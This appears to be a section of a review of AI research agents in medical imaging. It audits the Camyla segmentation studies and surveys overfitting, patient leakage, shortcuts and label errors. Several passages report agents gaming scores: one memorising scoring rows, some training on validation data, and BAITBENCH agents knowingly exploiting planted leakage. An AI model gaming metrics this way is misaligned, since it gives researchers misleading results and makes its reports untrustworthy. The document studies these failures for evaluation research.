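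These systems used older language models, and newer agents don't all behave this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the code and model calls from two research projects and found no significant cheating. The agents started with more marketable claims but replaced them with negative results. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two agents with identical instructions for analysing recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its solutions general even when that lowered its score, while the other went as far as memorising the rows used for scoring.

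### The gap between validation and test scores

An agent can also get misleadingly good results without seeing any test data. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its methods on data from six models, while the researchers withheld data from a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

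Choosing from more candidates can make the final choice worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) had a language model write programs that look for patterns in DNA, and selected among them with a small test that stood in for the full benchmark. For one pool of programs, the chosen program's score on the full benchmark fell as the number of candidates grew, because a larger sample was more likely to include a program that did well only on the small test.

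Several studies have used the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench to measure how much better agents would do if they chose their submissions by test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which they would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their runs. Many researchers blamed overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead suspected noisy scoring, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect validation scores.

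To find out, they fixed the splits in advance, hid the validation labels and used a separate program for scoring. With these controls, their system's average percentile against human entrants rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, the average barely changed, from 56.8 to 56.3 over the same period. Selecting on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as selecting on unseen data, which supports the explanation that inconsistent scoring caused most of the problem.

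Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, again measured the gap between the submission with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, this time with a newer language model. The gap was 1.9 percentile points when one agent worked in a single session for 24 hours, and 6.8 points when the system chose among independent runs. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the best test score is also partly due to luck.

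The researchers suggest that independent runs do worse because each makes its own validation split, so their scores aren't comparable. In a 12-hour test, giving all the runs a common starting point with a shared split cut the gap between the selected submissions and the best available ones from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the selected submissions scored no better than before, because the best available ones were now worse.

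*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can search for a long time without overfitting. The agents tried up to several hundred models on each of eight datasets and saw only each model's validation score. Validation and test performance stayed close throughout. The agents did just as well when they saw only whether a model had beaten the previous best.

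The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the actual validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was more than 10% better than the test result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained directly on the validation data.

The reassuring results came from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, far more than most segmentation studies have. Bertran and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for the version with yes-or-no feedback. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the validation accuracy lies within 4.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. With 62 examples, the same formula gives 42 points, which is too wide to be useful, although actual gaps are usually much smaller than this worst-case limit.

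*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect of small selection sets on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classifying short texts. In one set of experiments, choosing the instructions with 256 examples instead of 16 reduced the overstatement of the gains by 21.2 percentage points on one task and 19.2 on the other. The real gains on new examples did not differ significantly between the two set sizes.

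## Camyla's 31 autonomous segmentation studies

Camyla's search makes lucky wins likely, because for each dataset it trains dozens of new networks and compares the best of them with the best of a smaller set of baselines. Gao and colleagues ran it twice on each of 31 segmentation datasets in February and March 2026 and published the results in April. They report that Camyla's networks beat the best baseline on 18 datasets in one run and 22 in the other, and that it wrote a paper about each of these 40 wins. Their tables show that Camyla can finish a segmentation study without help on a wide range of datasets, but not that its new networks are generally better than a well-trained U-Net.

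### The benchmark and the training software

Gao and colleagues built their benchmark, CamylaBench, from every segmentation dataset with public images and pixel-level labels that the journal *Scientific Data* published in 2025. This rule kept them from picking tasks that suited their system. The datasets range from 24 MRI scans of tongue muscles to 10,662 frames from spinal endoscopy. The best baseline's Dice score is 0.14 on the endoscopy frames and 0.96 on one set of dental X-rays. The team developed Camyla on five randomly chosen datasets and kept the other 26 "blind", meaning unused during development.

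Camyla's agents use CamylaNet, which reduces nnU-Net to three functions. The first measures the dataset and preprocesses it, the second trains a network, and the third predicts masks and computes Dice and HD95.

The baselines come from a bank of 14 established networks. Nine accept 2D images and ten accept 3D scans, so no dataset has all 14 as baselines. nnU-Net was the best baseline on 16 datasets and U-Mamba on 10.

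### From a dataset to a manuscript

Camyla first looks up the baseline scores. It then searches PubMed and other databases for recent papers on the same organ, scan type and task, and extracts problems they leave open. Three agents each propose a new network, one told to be creative, one to be rigorous and one to focus on the medical domain. A fourth agent picks the winner on six criteria, including novelty and coherence. Several of the published examples replace the direct links between the two halves of a U-Net with some form of attention.

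Each dataset gets up to three proposals with ten trials each. In every trial, two coding agents write competing versions of the network, and Camyla trains both and keeps the one with the higher Dice score. If nothing beats the baseline, the study ends without a paper. Otherwise, Camyla measures what each new module adds by retraining the winning network with that module removed or replaced by a plain convolution.

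Before the writing starts, an agent compares the proposal with the winning code and rewrites the method description to match what the code does. Other agents draw the figures, write the sections and look up references, a median of 24 per paper. Two rounds of revision follow, one to fix contradictions and repeated passages and one to remove phrases typical of language models.

The two runs differ in the language model that generates the proposals, DeepSeek V3.2 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other. Gao and colleagues used two cheaper models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, for the experiments. Language model fees averaged $23 per dataset in the DeepSeek run and $26 in the Sonnet run.

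### Choosing the next trial

After each trial, Camyla has to decide whether to refine an earlier attempt or start a new one. It treats the attempts as branches of a tree and first converts every Dice score into a quality q between −1 and 1:

q = (Dice − baseline) / (1 − baseline) if the trial matches or beats the baseline

q = −(baseline − Dice) / baseline if it falls short

If the code crashes, the trial gets the quality of its nearest working ancestor minus 0.2, so that one bug doesn't sink a good idea. Let Q be a branch's average quality, n its number of trials, K the number of branches, and T the total number of trials plus K. The scores are:

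Existing branch = Q + 1.5 × (1 + Q)³ × √T / (1 + n)

New branch = 1.5 × √T / (1 + K)

Camyla picks the branch with the highest score. The first term favours branches that have done well, and dividing by 1 + n favours branches with few trials. The cube sharply reduces the second advantage for low-quality branches, so a branch with an average quality of −0.5 keeps only an eighth of it.

One of the published search records, for outlining nasopharyngeal cancer on MRI, allows a check of the formula. The baseline was 0.6063, and the first four networks under one proposal scored 0.4571, 0.4464, 0.5019 and 0.5347. With four branches of one trial each, T is 8. For the fourth branch:

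Q = −(0.6063 − 0.5347) / 0.6063 = −0.118

Score = −0.118 + 1.5 × 0.882³ × √8 / 2 = 1.34

The other three branches score 0.66, 0.58 and 1.03, and a new branch scores 1.5 × √8 / 5 = 0.85. Camyla should therefore have refined the fourth network. According to the record, it instead started a fifth from scratch, which scored 0.3389, and then three more. It refined a network only after starting all eight. It chose the seventh, which rose from 0.5515 to 0.6088 and then 0.6134.

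Some passages of the paper use "branch" to mean a whole proposal, but that reading doesn't explain the record either, because Camyla is supposed to build on the best available trial within a branch. A separate rule may govern the first few trials, but the paper doesn't describe one.

Once any trial beats the baseline, Camyla drops the formula and keeps refining the best network found so far.

### Memory and the audit for missing modules

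An agent that carries the full logs of 30 trials in its context soon loses track of what matters, so Camyla keeps three layers of memory. After each trial, it reduces the log to two or three sentences on what changed and why the result differed. For each proposal, it keeps a table of all trials with their scores and a status that distinguishes coding failures from failed ideas. When a proposal ends, Camyla condenses the table into a few general lessons and passes them, along with the best network, to the next proposal.

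Camyla's most useful idea may be its audit for missing modules. A coding agent that struggles with a complicated module often substitutes something trivial so that the program runs. The low score then looks like evidence against the proposal, even though the trial didn't test the proposal. After every trial that falls short, a diagnostic agent therefore writes five suggestions, at least one of which must come from comparing the proposal with the code.

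One task was to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in a set of retinal photographs. The second trial had a Dice score of 0.684, below the baseline of 0.714. The diagnostic agent reported that the code lacked a learned component central to the proposal. One coding agent added it and doubled the resolution of the attention step, which raised Dice to 0.768. The other coding agent followed two different suggestions from the same report and scored 0.675.

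The first agent made two changes at once, so the missing component may not account for the whole improvement. Retraining alone can also change the score a lot on this dataset. Later in the same study, the score rose from 0.799 to 0.819 in a trial that kept the previous network and only fixed a working-directory setting.

The diagnoses don't always steer the search away from a bad idea. On MRI scans of the intestine, all ten networks under the first proposal were variants of one design, and the best scored 0.676 against a baseline of 0.718. None of the 60 trials across the two runs beat that baseline.

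Gao and colleagues tested the search formula, the memory and the diagnoses by removing each in turn on the five development datasets. The full system's mean gain is 1.85 Dice points in the main text but 4.14 in the appendix. The individual scores in the appendix average to 4.14, so the error is probably in the main text. Both give 4.8 as the average trial at which the full system first beat the baseline, but the four individual figures in the appendix average 8.25.

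Most of the 4.14 comes from one set of lung cancer scans. Over the other four datasets, the mean gain is 0.5 points for the full system, about zero without the search formula or the diagnoses, and −0.3 without the memory. With one run per setup, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Wins on 18 and 22 datasets

The win counts include near-ties, where Dice is within half a point of the best baseline's and HD95 is lower. Gao and colleagues report the wins and the mean gains over all 31 datasets. The other rows are calculated from their individual scores.

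| | DeepSeek run | Sonnet run |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on all 31 datasets | 18 | 22 |
| Wins on the 26 blind datasets | 14 | 18 |
| Blind datasets with Dice more than 0.5 points higher | 12 | 8 |
| Blind datasets with Dice more than 0.5 points lower | 6 | 7 |
| Mean gain on all 31, Dice points | 1.89 | 1.18 |
| Mean gain on the 26 blind, Dice points | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| Median gain on the 26 blind, Dice points | 0.39 | 0.14 |

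The Sonnet run has more wins but smaller gains because half of its wins, 11 of 22, were decided by the HD95 tie-break. In four of those 11, the new network's Dice was slightly below the baseline's. The rule also only identifies wins, so a network that loses by five Dice points counts the same as one that ties on Dice and has a slightly higher HD95. By Dice alone, with the same half-point margin for wins and losses, the Sonnet run's networks beat the baseline on eight blind datasets and lost on seven.

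The two runs also differed in which datasets they improved most. On the retinal photographs, the DeepSeek run gained 10.5 points and the Sonnet run lost 1.7. On ultrasound scans of the kidney, the Sonnet run gained 12.9 points and the DeepSeek run gained nothing. Gao and colleagues cite the correlation between the two runs' Dice scores, 0.978 on the 16 datasets that both won, as evidence of consistency. That figure mostly reflects how much easier some datasets are than others, since any two reasonable networks would score high on teeth and low on lung tumours. The correlation between the two runs' gains across the 26 blind datasets is about 0.15.

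### One set of cases for choosing and scoring

The 26 blind datasets were new to Camyla's developers, but Camyla's search had already used the cases that produced the final scores. Camyla published the same scores it had used to choose which network to keep and to decide when it had succeeded. In the retinal study, the best trial's Dice score was 0.8191 both during the search and in the final results. In the nasopharyngeal study, it was 0.6134 in both.

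The case counts suggest that those scores came from a single fold of a five-fold split. The significance test covers 374 of the 1,867 X-rays in the bone tumour dataset, 134 of the 670 images in the breast ultrasound dataset and eight of the 40 in the retinal dataset, which is one fifth of each. Gao and colleagues describe no further test set.

The baselines have some of the same advantage, because the best one was also picked by its score on that fold. But there were only nine or ten baselines to pick from, while the DeepSeek run averaged 28 trials per dataset and the Sonnet run 17, with two networks in each trial.

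This undermines the significance tests. Gao and colleagues test the number of wins against the assumption that a new network would beat the baseline half the time, which they call conservative. On the blind datasets, the one-sided p-value is 0.42 for the DeepSeek run and 0.04 for the Sonnet run. Even the 0.04 is too favourable, because a rate of one half fits a comparison between a single new network and one equally good baseline. With 30 new networks and 14 equally good baselines, luck alone would produce a win rate of about 68%, and the Sonnet run won on 69% of the blind datasets. The correct chance rate for Camyla is unknown, because many of its trial networks were much worse than the baselines and had little chance of a lucky win.

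Gao and colleagues' lowest p-value against a win rate of one half is 0.002. They get it by counting a dataset as won if either of the two runs won it, which gives 24 of 31 datasets (77%). But if each run independently had a 50% chance of winning, at least one would be expected to win on 75% of datasets.

The paper also reports a paired test for each of the 40 wins, and 20 remain significant after correction for multiple testing. For 3D scans, these tests treat every slice as a separate case although neighbouring slices look alike, a weakness the paper acknowledges. The tests also compare the baseline with a network that the search had picked for its score on those same patients. In the Sonnet run, the test on bone tumours is marked highly significant although the new network's Dice was 0.0003 lower than the baseline's.

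### Baselines that were too low

The largest gain in either run was on NLSTseg, a set of lung cancer scans and one of the five development datasets, where the DeepSeek run raised Dice from 0.232 to 0.418. Two existing tools also scored far above the baseline. Auto-nnU-Net, which tunes nnU-Net's settings automatically, scored 0.473, and AutoSeg3D, which chooses among standard networks and can combine them, scored 0.418. So the baseline networks had probably not trained properly on these scans. Without NLSTseg, the DeepSeek run's mean gain falls from 1.89 to 1.33 points.

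For HRUS-MBT, a set of ultrasound scans of mouse brain tumours, the paper gives two baselines. In its list of datasets, the best baseline is nnU-Net, with a Dice of 0.501, but the main comparison uses 0.427. The DeepSeek run scored 7.9 points above the lower baseline and 0.5 above the higher one, while the Sonnet run scored 5.1 points above the lower baseline and 2.3 below the higher one.

The higher figure is probably correct, because it also appears in the paper's comparison with another automated tool and in the list of datasets in the copy on Gao and colleagues' project website. With that baseline, the mean gain on the blind datasets falls to 1.17 points for the DeepSeek run and 0.42 for the Sonnet run. The Sonnet run's networks are then more than half a point better than the baseline on seven blind datasets and worse on eight.

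### Training time

Gao and colleagues state that Camyla beat the baselines "under identical training budgets". But according to their appendix, an agent decided whether to train for 100 or 1,000 epochs, depending on how training was going. The paper doesn't list how long each network was trained. The nnU-Net documentation page *common questions* gives 1,000 epochs as the fixed length of a run.

The total computing time suggests that most of Camyla's networks trained for 100 epochs rather than 1,000. The experiments took 5,462 GPU-hours and produced more than 2,700 networks, or about two hours per network. In the benchmark by Isensee and colleagues, a full training run of the original nnU-Net took nine hours. The comparison was unfair if some baselines trained for 100 epochs and the winning network for 1,000. If they all trained for 100, it was fair, but the baselines were weaker than a normal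 nnU-Net.

The reported computing time is probably too low as well. The figure of 28 days on eight processors assumes that a study stops after the first proposal that beats the baseline. The retinal study beat the baseline with its first proposal, but it tested two more and took its final score from the third.

### Whether the benchmark is free of contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has already learned from its test material or from published results on it. Gao and colleagues call CamylaBench "contamination-free" because its datasets "did not exist in the public domain until 2025". That reasoning would hold for language models trained before 2025, but the runs used models that were current in early 2026, and the paper doesn't give their training dates. Two of the datasets, BONBID2023 and Endoscapes2023, also have names that suggest earlier releases.

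Contamination matters less here than on a benchmark where the language model answers questions itself. Camyla's language models write a network that learns to segment from the scans, so a memorized mask would not help. Having memorized which designs did well on a dataset could help, but Camyla might legitimately find the same information in its literature search.

### Camyla against other agents

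Gao and colleagues gave six other agent setups the CamylaNet documentation and ran them on the 26 blind datasets. Four use autoresearch, a simple loop released by Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent edits the code, runs the experiment, reads the score and tries again. The other two are versions of The AI Scientist. The last column counts cases of proposal drift, where the experiment departed from the method it was meant to test.

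| System | Finished | Beat the baseline | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camyla, DeepSeek run | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| Camyla, Sonnet run | 26 | 18 | 0 |
| autoresearch, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| autoresearch, Claude Code with MiniMax 2.5 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| autoresearch, Claude Code with GLM 4.7 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| autoresearch, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist | 18 | 5 | not reported |
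| The AI Scientist-v2 | 12 | 3 | not reported |

Camyla's clearest advantage is that it finishes its studies. In the simple loop, MiniMax and GLM models finished 15 and 16 of the 26 studies, and Camyla's experiments ran on models from the same two families. Camyla's scaffold must therefore account for much of the difference, which supports the paper's argument that better infrastructure can matter more than a better language model.

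The evidence that Camyla finds better networks is weaker. The loop with MiniMax beat the baseline in 12 of the 15 studies it finished, a higher rate than either Camyla run, though those studies may have been easier. The paper also compares mean Dice across systems, but each system's mean covers only the datasets it completed, so the means describe different tasks. Gao and colleagues don't report how many trials or how much computing time the other agents had.

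Gao and colleagues assign Camyla a drift rate of zero "by construction" rather than measuring it, on the grounds that Camyla writes its own proposals and keeps the code in line with them. Their own examples show that the code did not always follow the proposal. In the bone tumour study, which is one of the 26, six networks based on the proposal failed. Camyla then dropped the proposal's central module, switched to another kind of attention and won. In the retinal study, the audit of the first winning network marked all three of the components it checked as simplified. The paper's introduction also makes the competing agents look worse than they were by pairing the best agent's completion rate, 69%, with MiniMax's drift rate, 54%. The best agent was Opus, which drifted on 15% of the datasets.

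Camyla's lead over tools that only tune or combine existing networks depends partly on one apparently failed run. Auto-nnU-Net averaged 0.643 over all 31 datasets, compared with 0.659 for Camyla's DeepSeek run and 0.652 for its Sonnet run. But Auto-nnU-Net scored exactly 0.00 on a set of stroke CT scans where the best baseline scored 0.27, which looks like a technical failure. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.664 for Auto-nnU-Net, 0.672 for the DeepSeek run and 0.664 for the Sonnet run. Adjusting nnU-Net's settings therefore did as well on average as the networks from the Sonnet run.

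### The review of the 40 manuscripts

Gao and colleagues considered it unethical to submit Camyla's papers to journals, so they had reviewers score them instead. They mixed the 40 manuscripts with 90 papers that people had published in 18 journals in 2025, and sorted the journals into three tiers. Five senior and ten junior reviewers each scored 30 papers without knowing which ones came from Camyla.

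The human reviewers read summary cards instead of the manuscripts. Each card listed the paper's problem, contributions, method, findings and conclusions. The cards removed differences in layout and style that might reveal that a paper was machine-written, but they also left out most of what a reviewer would need to find a mistake, such as the data split or an implausible baseline.

| Scored by | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Camyla |
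|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers, cards, 0 to 5 | 3.36 | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Junior reviewers, cards, 0 to 5 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.43 | 3.05 |
| Five AI models, cards, 0 to 5 | 3.64 | 3.05 | 2.49 | 3.61 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, full papers | 5.69 | 4.60 | 4.42 | 4.69 |

The paper's main claim, that Camyla's manuscripts reach the boundary between the top two tiers, relies on the five senior reviewers. They wrote 150 reviews, and if papers were assigned evenly, only about a dozen of those were of top-tier papers. With so few reviews, a difference of 0.05 between Camyla and the top tier is not meaningful. The junior reviewers scored Camyla below the second tier, and the average across all 15 reviewers also puts it lower, at 3.137 against 3.145. The paper's table also labels the human scores "provisional".

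Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, was the only judge that read complete manuscripts. It scored Camyla's slightly above the second tier and a full point below the top one. The five AI models that read only the cards gave Camyla and the top tier nearly equal scores, so the cards may leave out weaknesses that are apparent in the full text.

Camyla also wrote papers only about its wins. No manuscript covers the 22 studies in which nothing beat the baseline.

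### The gains that hold up best

Excluding the mouse ultrasound scans, whose baseline is doubtful, both runs beat the baseline by more than two points on only three blind datasets. On two of these, Auto-nnU-Net achieved much of the gain without a new network. On MRI scans of cirrhotic livers, it scored 0.847, compared with 0.818 for the baseline and 0.860 and 0.850 for Camyla's runs. On CT scans of liver cancer, it scored 0.585, compared with 0.532 for the baseline and 0.616 and 0.554 for Camyla's runs.

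The third dataset, MRI scans of brain metastases, is the best evidence that Camyla can design a better network. Camyla's two runs scored 0.515 and 0.507, compared with 0.462 for the best baseline and 0.438 and 0.436 for the two automated tools. But these scores come from only about nine scans, a fifth of the dataset's 44, and the search had used the same scans to choose the winner. Researchers could check whether the gain is real by training Camyla's network and the baseline for 1,000 epochs each, with several seeds, and testing both on new patients.

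## Leakage, shortcuts and labels in classification experiments

Classification is the easiest of the three experiments to run. Each image needs only one label, so the agent has no masks to resample. It can download a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, replace the last layer and train it in minutes. The general agents in ReX-MLE's companion tests matched the human reference at detecting cancer in tissue images but could not outline structures in tissue.

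Classification is the easiest of these experiments to get wrong without noticing. A bad segmentation usually looks wrong when someone overlays it on the scan. A classifier returns only one score per image, and that score can be right because of something that tends to accompany the diagnosis, such as the patient's identity, the make of the scanner or a chest tube. Often the only sign of the problem is a very good result, which an agent working to improve performance has little reason to question.

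### Patients on both sides of the split

One brain MRI contains many slices, so the scans of 200 people give thousands of images. If a program splits these slices at random into training and test sets, most test slices have close neighbours from the same scan in the training set. The network can then label a test slice by matching it to training slices from the same person.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this inflates accuracy. They trained three networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. In one set of runs they kept each person's slices together, and in the other they divided the slices at random. The table gives test accuracy for one network, ResNet-18. Guessing would give about 50%.

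| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| Alzheimer's (OASIS), small samples | 34 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 68.7% | 96.9% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 48.1% | 96.1% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 51.4% | 92.6% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 50.8% | 93.7% |

For the last row, the team gave each person a random diagnosis, so the scans held no information about it. The network still reached 94% when slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, which it could only do by recognising people. An agent could run the same test on other datasets with one more training run. If accuracy stays well above chance after the agent shuffles the labels between patients, the split leaks.

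The effect of leakage on a well-trained network may be smaller than the table shows. ResNet-18 fitted its training slices almost perfectly in nearly every run, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised the scores without leakage.

The inflation is also smaller when the disease is easy to see. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 slices from 233 patients with one of three kinds of brain tumour. They trained four networks under a random split and a patient split, with the same number of images of each tumour type in every fold. Balanced accuracy, the share of each type that the network gets right, averaged across types, was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher with the random split. For ResNet50 it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which means about 70% fewer errors. The random split also put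 ResNet50 ahead of DenseNet121, which had led under the patient split, though this reversal did not recur with other seeds.

The original release of these slices records a patient number for each one, but a public collection that reuses some of them has slices from the same patient in both its training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 of the collection's 1,600 test images back to the original release. For 192 of the 201, the training set contained another slice of the same patient. An agent that uses the collection's official split will have the same leak in its experiment.

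Paired organs create a similar risk. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) notes that a random split of retinal photographs can put a patient's left eye in training and the right eye in testing. It also cites a review in which more than half of the papers on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease with convolutional networks may have had leakage. Readers often can't tell whether a study had this problem. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that few of those that applied convolutional networks to them reported splitting the data by person. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes another team's attempt to replicate an Alzheimer's classifier with published accuracies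 of up to 99.99%. The team got much closer to those figures when they split the slices at random, but their median accuracy was still only 84%.

Leakage can also happen before training starts. Suppose an agent measures 10,000 features in the scans of 50 patients, and none of the features is related to the disease. By chance, about 10 will differ between sick and healthy patients at p < 0.001. If the agent selects those 10 using all 50 patients and then divides the data into training and test sets, its classifier will look accurate because the selection already used the test patients' diagnoses. Augmenting the images before the split puts altered copies of test images into the training set. Searching for duplicates only within each set misses images that appear in both. Computing the average brightness from all images, including the test images, is usually a milder error because it uses no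 labels.

### Hospitals, scanners and chest drains

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove it, because images of new patients from the same hospital contain the same shortcut.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from those sources and from Indiana. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower when each training source was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

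The AUROC on the combined X-rays was so high because 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network could use the source of an X-ray in a similar way, since the team trained another network to identify the source and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and the NIH.

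To test this explanation, the team built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were split between the two sources. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on the sources it was trained on. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on the training sources but not on the Indiana data.

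The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on a single source did not perform significantly worse in Indiana, although they did perform worse on patients from each other's training sources.

A drop of this size can also occur within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, whose collection period ran almost a year longer.

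Treatment devices are another common shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to spot the drain. Such a network is least useful for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 build imaging models from clinicians' plain-language requests. When the request drew on clinicians' knowledge of drains, the team's measure of reliance on the shortcut, a partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from X-rays with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. AUROC for patients without a drain improved in every group tested.

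So an agent can reduce a shortcut once somebody has pointed it out, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have found this one by itself. The finished model still missed about a third of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

Some early machine-learning studies of COVID-19 had shortcuts or leakage in their data. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, screened 2,212 papers and preprints uploaded between 1 January and 3 October 2020 and reviewed the 61 that passed their quality checks. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some studies had compared adult COVID-19 patients with children, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. Only 13 of the 61 studies reported a test on outside data, and in one of these the "external" dataset contained the training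 data.

These mistakes come from assembling a dataset out of whatever is available, with sick patients from one source and healthy ones from another. An agent that can find and merge public datasets can make the same mistakes much faster.

### Labels that record something else

A classifier learns to predict its labels, which may not match the patient's actual disease. Hospitals hold too many X-rays for experts to relabel, so researchers often use a program that extracts diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. Zech and colleagues used such programs for the NIH and Mount Sinai images, while people had labelled the Indiana images after reading the reports. Part of the drop in performance on the Indiana images may therefore come from a different working definition of pneumonia.

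Random label errors lower measured accuracy and shrink the differences between models. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Systematic errors do more harm because a network can learn them, and repeating them raises its score on a test set with the same errors.

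*Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) found a systematic error in a dataset that combines 29,083 chest X-rays with hospital records. For all 6,074 patients with more than one X-ray, the eight diagnostic labels were identical on every image, even when the images came from admissions years apart, because the labels described a single admission. An X-ray of a healthy chest could be labeled "pneumonia" because the patient caught it two years later. The laboratory values and vital signs were also constant for each patient and almost always unique to that patient, so they could be used to identify the patient. Splitting the data by patient stops a model from exploiting this, but researchers still have to rebuild the labels for each admission.

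Labels can also be circular. Roberts and colleagues found COVID-19 studies in which the diagnosis came from the images themselves. If a radiologist labels a scan "COVID-19" because it shows typical shadows, the network learns to find typical shadows. An infected patient with clear lungs then counts as healthy, and missing the infection is scored as a correct answer. Most of the studies with private data avoided this by using a laboratory test as the reference.

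An agent can't discover any of this from the training curves or the score. It would have to read how the dataset's makers produced the labels and compare the dates of images and diagnoses, if the files include them.

### Prevalence and calibration

Even with clean data and correct labels, a classifier's usefulness depends on how common the disease is where doctors use it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are really sick:

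PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 10% of patients are sick, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones out of every 1,000, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 50%. At 1% prevalence, it will flag 9 sick patients and 99 healthy ones, for a PPV of about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the same model has a PPV of 90%.

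Predicted probabilities shift in the same way. If a network learned from data with prevalence p and doctors use it where the prevalence is q, its predicted odds need a correction:

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If a network trained at Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence of 34.2% predicts a 50% risk of pneumonia, correcting for a prevalence of 1% lowers that risk to about 1.9%. The correction assumes that pneumonia and healthy lungs look the same in both places, which the results across hospitals give some reason to doubt.

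Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted risk for their networks. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai patients.

Leakage can hide poor calibration. In the brain tumour experiment, ResNet50's expected calibration error was 0.032 when the data were split by patient and 0.003 when they were split at random. An agent that checked calibration on the leaky random split would have found it nearly perfect.

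### What agents do when the data leak

No published study seems to have planted leakage or a shortcut in a set of medical images and counted how often AI agents notice it. The closest tests use tables of numbers.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with planted flaws and told them to get the best score on a public test set. The flaw in one task closely resembles patient leakage. Many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and each source shifts the correct answer by its own fixed amount. The same sources appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can look up the shift instead of predicting it. A hidden test set with new sources exposes this. Language models judged that the agents had exploited the flaw in 82.5% of runs. The rate was 72.5% on a task with near-duplicate rows and 57.1% over all three tasks.

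In most cases the agents seem to have noticed that they were exploiting a flaw. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of the runs in which they exploited one. Adding a rule against leakage and overlapping sources to the instructions lowered the overall rate of exploitation only from 60.2% to 54.0%, though GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

These figures overstate how often an agent would create a leak itself, because Prasad and colleagues had fixed the split and the instructions rewarded the public score. But the tasks were easier than those on an imaging dataset in one respect, because the overlapping sources had visible identifiers. Both AI scientist systems in the experiments by Luo and colleagues refrained from training on test data, but doing so would not help against patient overlap, where the leak is in the training data themselves.

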